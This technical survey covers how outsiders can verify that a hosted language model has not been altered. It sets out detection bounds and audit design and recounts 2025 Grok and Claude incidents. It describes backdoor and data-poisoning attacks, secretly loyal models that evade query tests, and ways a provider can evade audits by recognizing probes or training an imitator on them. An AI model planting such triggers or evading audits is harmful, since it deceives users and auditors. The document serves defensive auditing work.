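# Formal threat models and detection guarantees for verifying that an AI model has not been altered

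## The verification problem and its basic terms

Most people who use a large language model don't have a copy of it. They send text to a company that runs the model and get text back. Model verification means establishing that the system producing those answers is the one that somebody published, tested or certified. A regulator who has approved a model for giving medical advice needs to do this, and so does a researcher who pays an outside host to run a named model and publishes results under that name.

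The *provider* runs the *served model*, which is whatever actually produces the answers. The *reference model* is the model the provider claims to serve, together with its declared system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), sampling settings, and numerical precision. The *verifier* tests whether the served model matches the reference model. A *perturbation* is any alteration of the served model relative to the reference model.

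Providers have ordinary commercial reasons to serve a model other than the one they advertise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points to the cost of running large models. A smaller model from the same family needs less memory and computation, and so does a quantized copy, in which the provider has rounded the model's numbers to fewer bits. A provider under heavy load may also send requests to whichever variant has spare capacity, with no intent to cheat.

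### Three questions that "integrity" covers

*AI Integrity*, a policy report (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modification. The definition covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its training data, and the infrastructure that trains and runs it. This breadth suits a policy report, but a verification scheme has to treat each part separately, because evidence about one may not show whether the others were modified.

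- Identity: does the served model equal the reference model?
- Provenance: did the developer produce the reference model as declared, from the declared data and by the declared procedure?
- Hidden behaviour: does the reference model do something that its tests have not brought out, for instance when an input contains a trigger, a phrase or circumstance that switches the behaviour on?

A model can pass an identity check and still be compromised, because the tampering may have happened during training. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. A host who serves R1 exactly as DeepSeek released it also serves that weakness. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious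 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so the contaminated share of a training set can be tiny. Provenance is hard to establish after the fact, and RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists the inability to verify a model's lineage as one reason tampering has become easier.

The most worrying form of hidden behaviour is secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs advance the interests of a particular actor without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The paper reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) that evade tests based on queries alone. Comparing such a model with a faithful copy of itself will show no difference, because the copy has the same loyalty.

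Identity can also fail when neither model is malicious, for example when a host secretly replaces the original with a smaller one. A model can only be altered relative to an original, so identity is the natural starting point for a claim about detection rates.

### What the verifier can see

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) sorts change-detection methods by the access they need. White-box methods need the model's weights or other internals. Grey-box methods need log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). Black-box methods use only the returned text.

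Access depends on what the provider chooses to expose. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven providers in March 2025 and found that seven returned some log probabilities, for between one and 20 of the top tokens. The other four, AWS Bedrock, Nebius AI, Mistral and Anthropic, returned none. Providers can also withdraw access. After researchers showed that a setting for biasing individual tokens could be used to reconstruct a model's full output scores, several large providers removed or restricted it.

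Log probabilities are useful where they are available. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports changes on live services in the second half of 2025, including one on xAI's grok-4 and three on a DeepSeek model hosted by Fireworks. It also reports a case at the host Chutes where the decoded tokens changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens. A detected change is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that someone swapped the model.

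The verifier's access to the served model is separate from its access to the reference model. An auditor of an open-weight model can have the complete reference on its own machines but receive only text from the provider. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the verifier has no weights, so it relies on a deployment it trusts, such as the developer's own service, and uses at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. *From Models to Services* (2026) observes that when the model is closed and the verifier has no reference weights, statistical auditing can only compare a service with its own past answers. This comparison can reveal drift, but it cannot show that the provider has served the wrong model since the first day.

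### Why a file hash works, and where it stops working

Checking that a model's weights are unaltered is nearly a solved problem when the verifier can read the loaded weights. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short digest, typically 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and for the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest. The developer publishes the digest of the reference weights, and the verifier compares it with the digest of the weights in use. An exact copy never causes a false alarm, and the chance of missing an altered file is negligible.

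The word "loaded" matters because someone may check a file on disk and then run another one. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) therefore requires that the digest of the checked bytes equal the approved digest and that the inference engine receive those same bytes. Its implementation reads the weights into memory once, verifies them there, and builds the engine's data structures from the same memory without reopening the file, so an attacker has no chance to swap the file between the check and its use.

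A verifier with access only through an API (the interface through which customers send requests) cannot read the provider's memory. The verifier can ask for a digest, but a digest only identifies a file and does not show that the provider used that file to produce a given answer. The digest of an open-weight model is public, so a provider running a cheaper model can copy it from the download page.

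A cooperating provider can supply the tie through a commitment (a short value that binds the provider to one model) or through attestation (a statement signed by hardware about the software it has loaded). In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server computes the digest of its loaded weights and includes it in the signed evidence. The verifier trusts the digest because it has already checked the server's code. Without the provider's cooperation, the auditor has only the model's answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls an audit that a client can run from returned text alone "unilateral".

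Even with perfect access, a weight hash covers only the weight file. A served model also includes a prompt, sampling code, compilers and a router that assigns requests to machines.

### The incidents of 2025

Chauvin and colleagues cite failures at xAI and Anthropic as motivation for their work. The companies' own accounts confirm these failures, with some qualifications.

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, went wrong three times. In February 2025 users noticed an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. On May 14 Grok began inserting remarks about South African race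 relations into unrelated conversations. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt that had circumvented code review. Chauvin and colleagues put the incidents down to "rogue employees or bad updates". For May, xAI's statement named no culprit, and the phrase about a rogue employee appeared in a reply from Grok itself.

The July incident is the most instructive for verification. Grok produced antisemitic posts after an update that, by xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), pulled in deprecated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI added, in a passage that NDTV quotes, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If so, a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. A comparison with the published prompt might have failed too. xAI had promised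 in May to publish Grok's prompts, but the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the published history lacked a line the company blamed in July (Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*), so a verifier relying on that history would have had the wrong reference.

Anthropic's failures came from accidental infrastructure faults. Chauvin and colleagues report that 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 were affected at the peak. This agrees with Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), but it describes only one bug in its worst hour. On August 5, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted.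 On Amazon's platform, the misrouted share never rose above 0.18%. Meanwhile, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable next token.

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began. It had access to the weights, the servers and its own benchmarks, but the benchmarks did not show the degradation, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Outside auditors have to find faults of this size with much less access.

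### Two kinds of error and the distance between models

With only answers to go on, the verifier runs a statistical test. The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that stands until the data contradict it. In the formulation of Cai and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that the served model and the reference model give the same probability to every answer on every prompt. The alternative is that they differ on some prompt. (Strict equality is too harsh in practice, since the same weights on different chips give slightly different numbers, and a usable null hypothesis must leave room for such honest variation.)

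The test can make two kinds of error. The *false-alarm rate*, α, is the probability of flagging an honest provider. The *miss rate*, β, is the probability of accepting a perturbed model. *Power*, the probability of catching a perturbed model, is 1 − β, though *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses β for power itself. Both rates are needed to judge a test, since one that never flags a provider has an α of zero but a β of one. Chauvin and colleagues therefore seek to minimize α + β.

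How small that sum can get depends on how different the two models are. The suitable measure is the *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions P and Q assign to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same outcome. Let P describe the data that an honest provider would generate and Q the data from a perturbed model. Any test amounts to a set R of outcomes on which the verifier raises the flag. Then α = P(R) and β = 1 − Q(R), so

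α + β = 1 − (Q(R) − P(R)) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

Equality holds when R is the set of all outcomes that are more likely under Q than under P. A test that flips a coin in doubtful cases is an average of tests that each use a fixed R, so the same limit applies. The limit also applies to a test that uses a neural network to score the answers.

For one toss of a fair coin and one of a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time, TV is 0.1, so α + β cannot fall below 0.9. Flagging a coin as bent when it lands heads gives α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, which meets the limit exactly, but these error rates are too high to be useful. More tosses help because P and Q then describe whole sequences, and these distributions are further apart. With 100 tosses, flagging at 59 heads or more gives a false-alarm rate of about 4% and a miss rate of about 38%. Flagging at 56 or more gives about 14% and 18%, and no other rule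 has a smaller sum. Getting both errors down to 5% takes about 270 tosses. If the bent coin lands heads 55% of the time, it takes about 1,080, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tosses needed.

### When the bad event never appears

Often the verifier looks for something it would recognize on sight, such as Thai characters in an English answer, and finds no case in n trials. If the trials are independent and the true rate is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)ⁿ. A rate remains plausible at 95% confidence if this chance is at least 5%. Since (1 − r)ⁿ is at most e^(−rn), any such rate satisfies e^(−rn) ≥ 0.05, so r ≤ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. After 300 answers with no case, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%.

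At the initial 0.8% rate of Anthropic's routing error, a random sample of 100 requests would have had about a 45% chance of containing no misrouted request. An auditor would have needed about 370 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one, compared with 18 at the August peak. These figures assume that requests are independent, but Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that a follow-up to a misrouted request was likely to reach the same wrong server. A hundred messages in one conversation therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent requests.

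The bound also applies only to the kind of input the verifier sampled. A backdoor that responds to one secret phrase may almost never activate in ordinary traffic, but an attacker who knows the phrase can activate it at will.

### A running example

A provider hosts an open-weight model. The auditor has the same weights and can generate as many reference answers as it likes, but the provider returns only text, one answer per request, and the auditor pays for each answer. The provider may be answering a randomly chosen 10% of requests with a cheaper model.

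This is a simple case of the mixture that Zhu and colleagues study:

served = (1 − q) × reference + q × alternative, with q = 0.1.

On any one prompt, the total variation distance between the served and reference output distributions is 0.1 times the distance between the cheaper model's and the reference's. It therefore cannot exceed 0.1, however bad the cheaper model is, and the false-alarm rate α and miss rate β of a test on one answer must sum to at least 0.9. Over n requests, every answer is genuine with probability 0.9ⁿ, and the auditor's data are then indistinguishable from an honest provider's. The miss rate is therefore at least 0.9ⁿ(1 − α). Holding both errors to 5% takes at least 28 requests, even if the auditor can recognize every substituted answer.

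Real substitutes are harder to detect. Suppose the best clue is a feature of the text that appears in 50% of genuine answers and 70% of the cheaper model's answers. If the provider replaced the model outright, an auditor would need about 60 requests to hold both error rates to 5%. If the provider used the cheaper model for only 10% of answers, the feature would appear in 52% of served answers instead of 50%, and the auditor would need roughly 6,800 requests. Cutting the substituted share by a factor of ten multiplies the number of requests needed by about a hundred.

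These counts assume that the provider picks its 10% without regard to which requests come from an auditor. Zhu and colleagues allow q to depend on the prompt and the history of the interaction, so a provider who can recognize an auditor's requests can set q to zero for only those requests.

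## How the adversary is defined

If the provider can recognize the auditor, even the 6,800 requests in the running example may not reveal an alteration. A detection rate therefore depends on both the test and the *adversary*, the party whose alterations the test has to catch. The adversary is usually the provider, but it can also be an employee of the provider, an intruder, or someone who tampered with the training data before the provider received the model.

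Cryptographers define an adversary by writing down the rules of a game. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues do this for a related problem. A client has stored a large file with an untrusted company and wants to check that the company still holds it, without downloading the file. In the game, the client first generates a secret key. The adversary then picks the file's blocks one at a time, seeing the client's verification tag for each before picking the next. Finally, the client issues a challenge that names some of the blocks, and the adversary has to answer it. The scheme is secure if, except with negligible probability, an adversary with feasible computing power can pass only when the client could recover the named blocks from the adversary.

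### What the definition has to fix

A claim about model verification needs to specify precisely what the adversary may alter, when it acts, what it knows about the test, whether it can recognize audit traffic, how much computing power it has, and what it wants. A claim that omits any of these can be true but useless.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) splits a provider's advertised claim into five parts that an adversary might alter: the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the decoding and serving settings, and API behaviour, such as how calls to outside tools are formatted. The test covers only text generation, so a provider could break tool calling and still pass. The paper also assumes that the reference endpoint is authentic and does not collude with the provider. Otherwise the adversary could alter both sides of the comparison so that they match.

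When the adversary acts matters just as much. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route for attacks on integrity. An identity test cannot detect this kind of attack because it happens before the reference model is fixed. A swap between certification and deployment is easier to catch, since the altered model stays in place while the verifier tests it. An adversary that acts on each request is the hardest to catch, because it can read the request before choosing which model answers. A certificate of "no alteration" that does not account for timing covers at best the moment of the test, and providers sometimes update models without notice.

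An adversary that knows the probes can route them to a genuine copy of the model and all other queries to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion. They point out that the genuine copy can also supply matching log probabilities, so richer access to the served model does not solve the problem.

Recognizing a probe is different from knowing it in advance, because a provider may identify a probe it has never seen from its style or sender. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. It notes that selective routing can make the substitution rate differ between audited traffic and ordinary users' traffic. An accurate measurement of the audited traffic can therefore mislead readers who assume it applies to ordinary users.

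Ateniese and colleagues limit the adversary's computing power to what is feasible for a given key length, and their guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being hard. *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability* (2012) studies storage schemes that need no such limit. In a behavioural audit of a model, the limit on computing power is mostly financial, and depends on whether the provider can afford to keep a genuine copy running or to train a cheap model to imitate it. Threat models for cryptographic proofs of computation must specify whether a cheating prover merely runs another model or may send anything at all, and those for replay schemes must specify whether the adversary knows the random seed used for sampling.

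The adversary's aim determines how small an alteration the test must detect. *IMMACULATE* (2026) assumes an economically motivated server, excludes attacks that would raise the server's own costs, and assumes that a malicious server misbehaves on at least 10% of queries. The running example uses the same share, and about 30 requests are then very likely to include an altered answer. If the adversary alters only one answer in 10,000, the chance that 30 requests include one is about 0.3%. A provider that wants to cut costs gains almost nothing from altering so few answers. However, Banerjee and Aarne's list of adversaries includes states, insiders, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents, and some of these could aim to alter just a single answer.

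### The order of moves

Suppose the served model behaves exactly like the reference on 99% of prompts, and a single answer to any of the other 1% is enough to reveal the alteration.

If the auditor publishes 1,000 probes before the provider builds the served model, the provider can make that model match the reference on all 1,000 and differ from it on any other input. The audit then guarantees nothing about inputs outside the published list, and publishing a longer list would not change that.

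Now let the provider fix the served model first. The auditor then draws 300 probes at random from the same distribution as users' prompts, and the provider cannot tell them from other requests. Each probe misses the alteration with probability 0.99, so the auditor finds it with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

About 95% of the possible sets of 300 probes catch any given alteration of this size, but every set misses at least one such alteration. An adversary who knows the probes before altering the model can therefore choose an alteration that escapes them, while a verifier who draws the probes at random after the alteration has about a 95% chance of catching it.

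Storage audits use the same formula. *Secure Cloud Storage Protocols with Data Dynamics Using Secure Network Coding Techniques* (2016) gives the detection probability as 1 − (1 − β)ˡ. Here β is the share of the file that the server has corrupted, and l is the number of random challenges. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that checking 460 random blocks detects a 1% corruption with more than 99% probability, regardless of file size. Their client picks the blocks with a fresh random key for each challenge, so the server cannot predict them.

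The analogy with file storage fails when the provider can recognize an audit. A storage company that has discarded a block cannot return it, even if it knows it is being challenged, whereas a model provider can keep a genuine copy and use it only for audits. Choosing blocks at random for each challenge is therefore enough to audit stored files, but a model audit that relies on answers alone also needs probes that the provider cannot recognize.

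Fixed probes have some value against an adversary with limited options. Suppose the provider must choose one of N ready-made substitutes, each of which differs visibly from the reference on at least 1% of prompts, and must use it for every request. The chance that at least one substitute passes all n random probes is at most N × 0.99ⁿ. With 1,000 substitutes, 986 probes keep this chance below 5%, even if the provider sees the probes before choosing. The same probes are useless if the provider can choose a model for each request or build one to pass them, so any claim of detection must include what the adversary may alter.

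### When the provider can recognize an audit

Drawing the probes late keeps them secret only briefly. Wu and colleagues note that once the auditor sends a nonce (a random value used once), it is no longer secret and the provider can inspect the request. Fresh probes prevent the provider from preparing exact answers in advance, but the provider may still recognize the type of question.

Partial recognition already does a lot of damage. If the provider recognizes a share d of the probes and answers those from the reference model, the detection probability in the example becomes

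1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − d))³⁰⁰.

It falls from 95% to 78% when the provider recognizes half of the probes, and to 26% when it recognizes 90%.

A provider that filters requests will also mistake some users for auditors. Let d be the share of audit requests that it treats as probes, and f the share of ordinary requests that it treats as probes. By the definition of total variation distance, d − f cannot exceed the distance between audit traffic and user traffic. If that distance is zero, the provider can give auditors genuine answers only by giving them to users equally often. "Cannot recognize" can therefore be defined as a distance of zero, provided that "traffic" includes the account, the timing and any repetition as well as the text.

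Existing tests differ in how closely they resemble ordinary use. Wu and colleagues measure average deviation by sending each of 12 fixed contexts 50 times, and they state that this part of their audit offers no guarantee against a provider that recognizes test queries perfectly. Zhu and colleagues send each natural prompt only once and describe their test as robust to adversarial providers by design. This design probably makes test traffic more like ordinary traffic, but it does not quantify the difference between them.

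### Public methods and secret choices

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers still follow this principle. Many people have to know a method, so it tends to leak, and it is much harder to replace than a key. In an audit, regulators and accused providers also need to inspect the method before they can trust its verdict, so only the random choices should be secret.

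*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a protocol in which the server attaches to every request a commitment to a record of the model's internal features, and the verifier then opens randomly chosen positions in that record. The adversary knows the probes, the decision threshold and the form of the scoring rule. The threat model excludes an adversary that retrains the whole model to fit the published probes, even though publishing them makes this attack possible.

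*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a provider trains on only some of the probes. Its test offers the served and reference models several tools that do the same job and compares how often each model picks each tool. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate the choices of one with 7 billion, using 48 probe templates. On those templates the test found no difference, with a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the provider is honest) of 1.00. On 12 templates not used in training, the p-value was 0.013 and the test flagged the substitute. Wang and colleagues recommend a separately scored set of private probes that auditors replace regularly. The result supports that advice, although it comes from one pair of models and would not have counted as a detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

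### Why reusing probes weakens a guarantee

Some secret probes work only once. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) describes a storage scheme in which the client encrypts its file and hides random check blocks in it. The company cannot tell these blocks from the rest, but each challenge reveals the positions of the ones it uses, so the number of challenges is limited. *Proofs of Retrievability via Hardness Amplification* (Dodis, Vadhan and Wichs, 2009) distinguishes bounded-use schemes such as this one from unbounded-use schemes. The scheme of Ateniese and colleagues allows unlimited challenges because the client can check any block and makes a new choice each time.

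For models, reusing probes weakens the guarantee even if the provider never identifies one. If the auditor keeps the same 300 secret probes and announces a pass or a fail after each audit, an alteration that passes once will pass every later audit. Fresh probes would give the auditor another 95% chance of detecting it each time. A provider that fails can try a different alteration. About one in 20 will pass by luck, so deterring the provider depends on the penalty for failed audits.

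The calculation for ready-made substitutes also extends to a provider that sees the auditor's verdicts. After T pass-or-fail verdicts, the provider has seen one of at most 2ᵀ possible histories, so its strategy can lead to at most 2ᵀ different models. The chance that n reused probes miss the model it ends up serving is therefore at most 2ᵀ × 0.99ⁿ. To keep that bound at 5%, the auditor needs about 69 extra probes per verdict, which brings the total after ten verdicts to 988 instead of about 300.

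A report that gives scores or lists the failed prompts reveals much more than a pass/fail verdict. The calculation also assumes that the provider learns nothing except the verdicts, which is optimistic when every probe passes through its servers. Wu and colleagues warn that repeated observation can turn a hidden probe set into a known one. When new probes are easy to produce, it is better for auditors to discard the old ones.

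### Three adversaries in *One Token Is Enough*

Tomáš Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (July 2026) sorts adversaries by how they respond to auditing. In its threat model, the client pays for a declared model X, and the provider controls everything between the request and the answer. The client chooses the prompts, the temperature (which sets how random the answers are) and the token limit. It sees the returned text and ordinary metadata, and can query a deployment of X that it trusts.

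- An oblivious provider substitutes another model and does not inspect the traffic.
- A filtering provider recognizes known audit prompts and sends them to the genuine X.
- An emulating provider tries to reproduce X's distribution of answers on any question with a small range of likely answers.

The test relies on the fact that language models are bad at being random. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. The full battery has ten such tasks, including colours, cities and coin flips, in four languages, which makes 40 cells. For each cell, the auditor compares the served answers P with the reference answers Q by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

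JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

The sums run over all possible answers. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The auditor averages the divergence over the cells and accepts the provider's claim if the average does not exceed a threshold.

Bruckner spent $34.44 to collect 326,047 responses from 165 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. In a genuine trial he compared two halves of one model's answers, and in an impostor trial he compared halves from two different models. At the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, both were 7.3% with all 40 cells, 9.5% with 16 cells (240 requests), and 10.6% with eight cells (about 120 requests).

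These results for the oblivious provider probably overstate the test's accuracy. The two halves of a genuine trial came from the same collection run, with their requests interleaved in time. When Bruckner compared different providers of the same model, the median distance rose from 0.140 to 0.227. The probability of ranking a random impostor as more distant than a random genuine endpoint fell from 0.971 to 0.880, though some of those providers may have been serving altered models. The impostor trials also paired models regardless of similarity, whereas a provider cutting costs would probably choose a closely related model. Related models tend to have similar fingerprints. A model's nearest neighbour came from its own family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

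The impostor trials replace one model entirely with another, so they do not show how well the test detects partial substitution. Wang and colleagues tried their own test on mixtures, and it detected GPT-4o-mini substituted for GPT-4o when the substitute supplied 60% of the answers, but not when it supplied 50%. They argue that having to serve so many genuine answers limits the benefit of cheating, but replacing half the answers still saves a provider a good deal.

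In Bruckner's data, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, lay at a distance of 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model, about the same as two halves of one model. In ten of 34 comparisons between providers of the same model, the distance exceeded the 5th percentile of impostor distances, meaning that the providers differed more than the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner overstates this result by describing the providers as differing more than two distinct models typically do. The most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and Parasail, did exceed the median impostor distance (0.716 against 0.463). Bruckner does not allege fraud, and lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as innocent explanations.

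Bruckner argues, without measurements, that a list of published prompts would not help a filtering provider much, because everyday questions can be reworded in many ways and the auditor can choose a wording at the time of the audit. Rewording works only if the fingerprint survives it or the auditor collects new reference answers for each wording. Bruckner leaves the experiment on rewording to future work. The provider might also recognize the audit by its repeated short questions and its 16-token cap on answers.

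The argument about a provider that emulates X is that matching X's answers on arbitrary prompts amounts to running X. This is convincing if the provider must match X on all possible prompts, but to pass this audit it only has to match short answers to simple questions, and a much smaller model may be able to do that. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' imitation experiment, in which the small model passed on the probes it had trained on and failed on new ones.

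## How perturbation and honest variation are defined

Wang and colleagues' imitation model matched the larger model on some prompts but shared none of its weights. Whether such a model counts as slightly or completely altered depends on how the verifier measures perturbation.

Five measures are in use. In the formulas below, θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights of the reference and served models. Pₓ and Qₓ are the probability distributions of their answers to a prompt x, Aₓ is the distribution of some other model's answers, and d is a distance between two such distributions. D is a distribution of prompts, for example those ordinary users send.

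| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Any changed bit | 1 if θ₁ ≠ θ₀, otherwise 0 |
| Weight distance | ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ |
| Average output distance | the mean of d(Pₓ, Qₓ) over prompts x from D |
| Substituted share | the ρ in Qₓ = (1 − ρ)Pₓ + ρAₓ |
| Affected mass | μ, the probability that a prompt x from D has d(Pₓ, Qₓ) > t |

### Changes to the weights

The strictest measure counts any changed bit in the weights. A file hash checks for this, and Chauvin and colleagues use it as their null hypothesis, that the weights are the same as before. But it treats a harmless edit like a complete replacement. For example, a ReLU unit, a common type of artificial neuron, outputs zero unless its input is positive. If no prompt ever makes a unit's input positive, the weights that carry its output onward can take any value without affecting an answer, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out. Like a hash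 of the weight file, the measure also misses every change made elsewhere.

Weight distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of weights. Chauvin and colleagues write an altered model as θ₁ = θ₀ + εh, where θ₀ is the original model, h is a direction of length one and ε is the distance, and use this form in a theorem about very small changes. Weight distance is a poor measure of how much behaviour differs, because many different sets of weights compute the same function.

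Reordering neurons is the simplest example. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, contains feed-forward layers of the form

FF(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where φ acts on each hidden neuron separately. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe what happens when a permutation matrix P shuffles the hidden neurons. The new weights are PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂Pᵀ. Since φ treats every neuron alike, P passes through it and meets Pᵀ on the other side, and the two cancel. The layer computes exactly what it did before.

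Take a layer with two neurons, f(x) = 5·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−2x). Its weights are (1, −2) going in and (5, 3) going out. Swapping the neurons gives (−2, 1) and (3, 5), which is a distance of √26, or about 5.1, from weights whose own length is only 6.2. The function has not changed at all. (On a real chip the last digits may change, because the chip now adds the same numbers in a different order.)

A tiny change in weights can also produce a large change in a model's function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the rule that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. A neuron with weights of 1 in and 1 out is therefore equivalent to one with 0.001 in and 1,000 out. Doubling the neuron's output through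 its incoming weight requires a change of 1 in the first case but only 0.001 in the second.

A verifier could try to correct for this by searching for the reordering that brings the two models closest together. Theus and colleagues note that finding the best match is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds, and they use an approximation. The verifier would also have to correct for changes other than reordering. Attention heads can change places, the matrices inside each head can absorb any invertible transformation and its inverse, and in many models the main stream of activations can be rotated. If the substitute has a different number of weights, the distance isn't defined.

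### Changes to the answers

Most users care about answers, which makes output distance the more natural measure. It requires a choice of d. The total variation distance is one option. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

summed over all answers y. It is infinite if the reference sometimes gives an answer that the served model never gives. Many providers discard very unlikely tokens, so KL can be infinite between two deployments that almost always behave alike.

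A third option, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares answers through a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two answers are:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

X and X′ are independent answers from the reference model, Y and Y′ from the served model, and E is the average. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a kernel based on the Hamming distance. Cai and colleagues write this kernel as the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. It compares only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the reference model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and the served model answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Any two answers then agree at one position on average, whichever models they come from, so the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. But the total variation distance is 1, because the models never give the same answer.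 Real alterations rarely preserve the token frequencies this exactly, and *Model Equality Testing* reports that the kernel works well in practice on quantization, watermarking and fine-tuning.

Averaging over prompts also loses information. An average total variation distance of 0.001 could mean that, on one prompt in 1,000, the served model gives only answers the reference would never give. About 3,000 random probes would expose this with 95% probability. The same average could mean that, on every prompt, a feature of the text appears in 50.1% of answers instead of 50%. An auditor relying on that feature would need about 2.7 million requests to hold both error rates to 5%.

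The substituted share ρ (the q of the running example) describes the provider's conduct directly, which is useful in a billing dispute. But it ignores how different the substitute is, so using a nearly perfect copy for every request scores 1, while sending 1% of requests to a malicious model scores 0.01. The auditor also generally can't work out ρ from the answers. In the running example, the telltale feature appeared in 52% of served answers, which would happen if a model with a rate of 70% answered a tenth of the requests or if a model with a rate of 52% answered all of them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* estimates the share from returned text, but gave an estimate of 0.53 when another base model had answered every request.

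An overall share also doesn't show which customers receive the substitute. A ρ of 1% could mean that every customer gets one substituted answer in 100, or that one customer in 100 gets only substituted answers. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list region, account tier and time among the circumstances that can determine which configuration answers a request. An auditor with one account may therefore receive either no substituted answers or only substituted ones.

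### Triggers and the mass of affected inputs

The affected mass μ is the natural measure for a backdoor, where the served model matches the reference except on a small set of trigger inputs. The probability that n random probes include at least one trigger is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ. If the trigger mass is one in a million, 10,000 probes have about a 1% chance of including a trigger, and a 95% chance requires about 3 million probes. Those 3 million probes would cost roughly $320 at the price Bruckner paid for very short answers, about a hundredth of a cent each.

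An attacker can easily choose a much rarer trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of eight words chosen at random from a list of 2,000, an auditor who knows the list and the sequence's length still has only a one in 2.6 × 10²⁶ chance of guessing it with each probe, so no practical number of probes is likely to find it. The average output distance doesn't help either, because it can't exceed the trigger mass when d is total variation and the models agree everywhere else.

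Rounding alone slightly changes the probabilities on almost every prompt, so with a threshold of t = 0, nearly any change of hardware would have an affected mass close to 1. If t is too high, the measure misses a change that is small on each prompt but present on all of them. The mass also depends on D, so a figure based on ordinary users' prompts does not measure how often an attacker will use the trigger.

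### What an honest provider may vary

Even a provider that serves the right weights will not reproduce the verifier's answers exactly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of adding several numbers can depend on the order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format widely used to run language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each result rounds back down.

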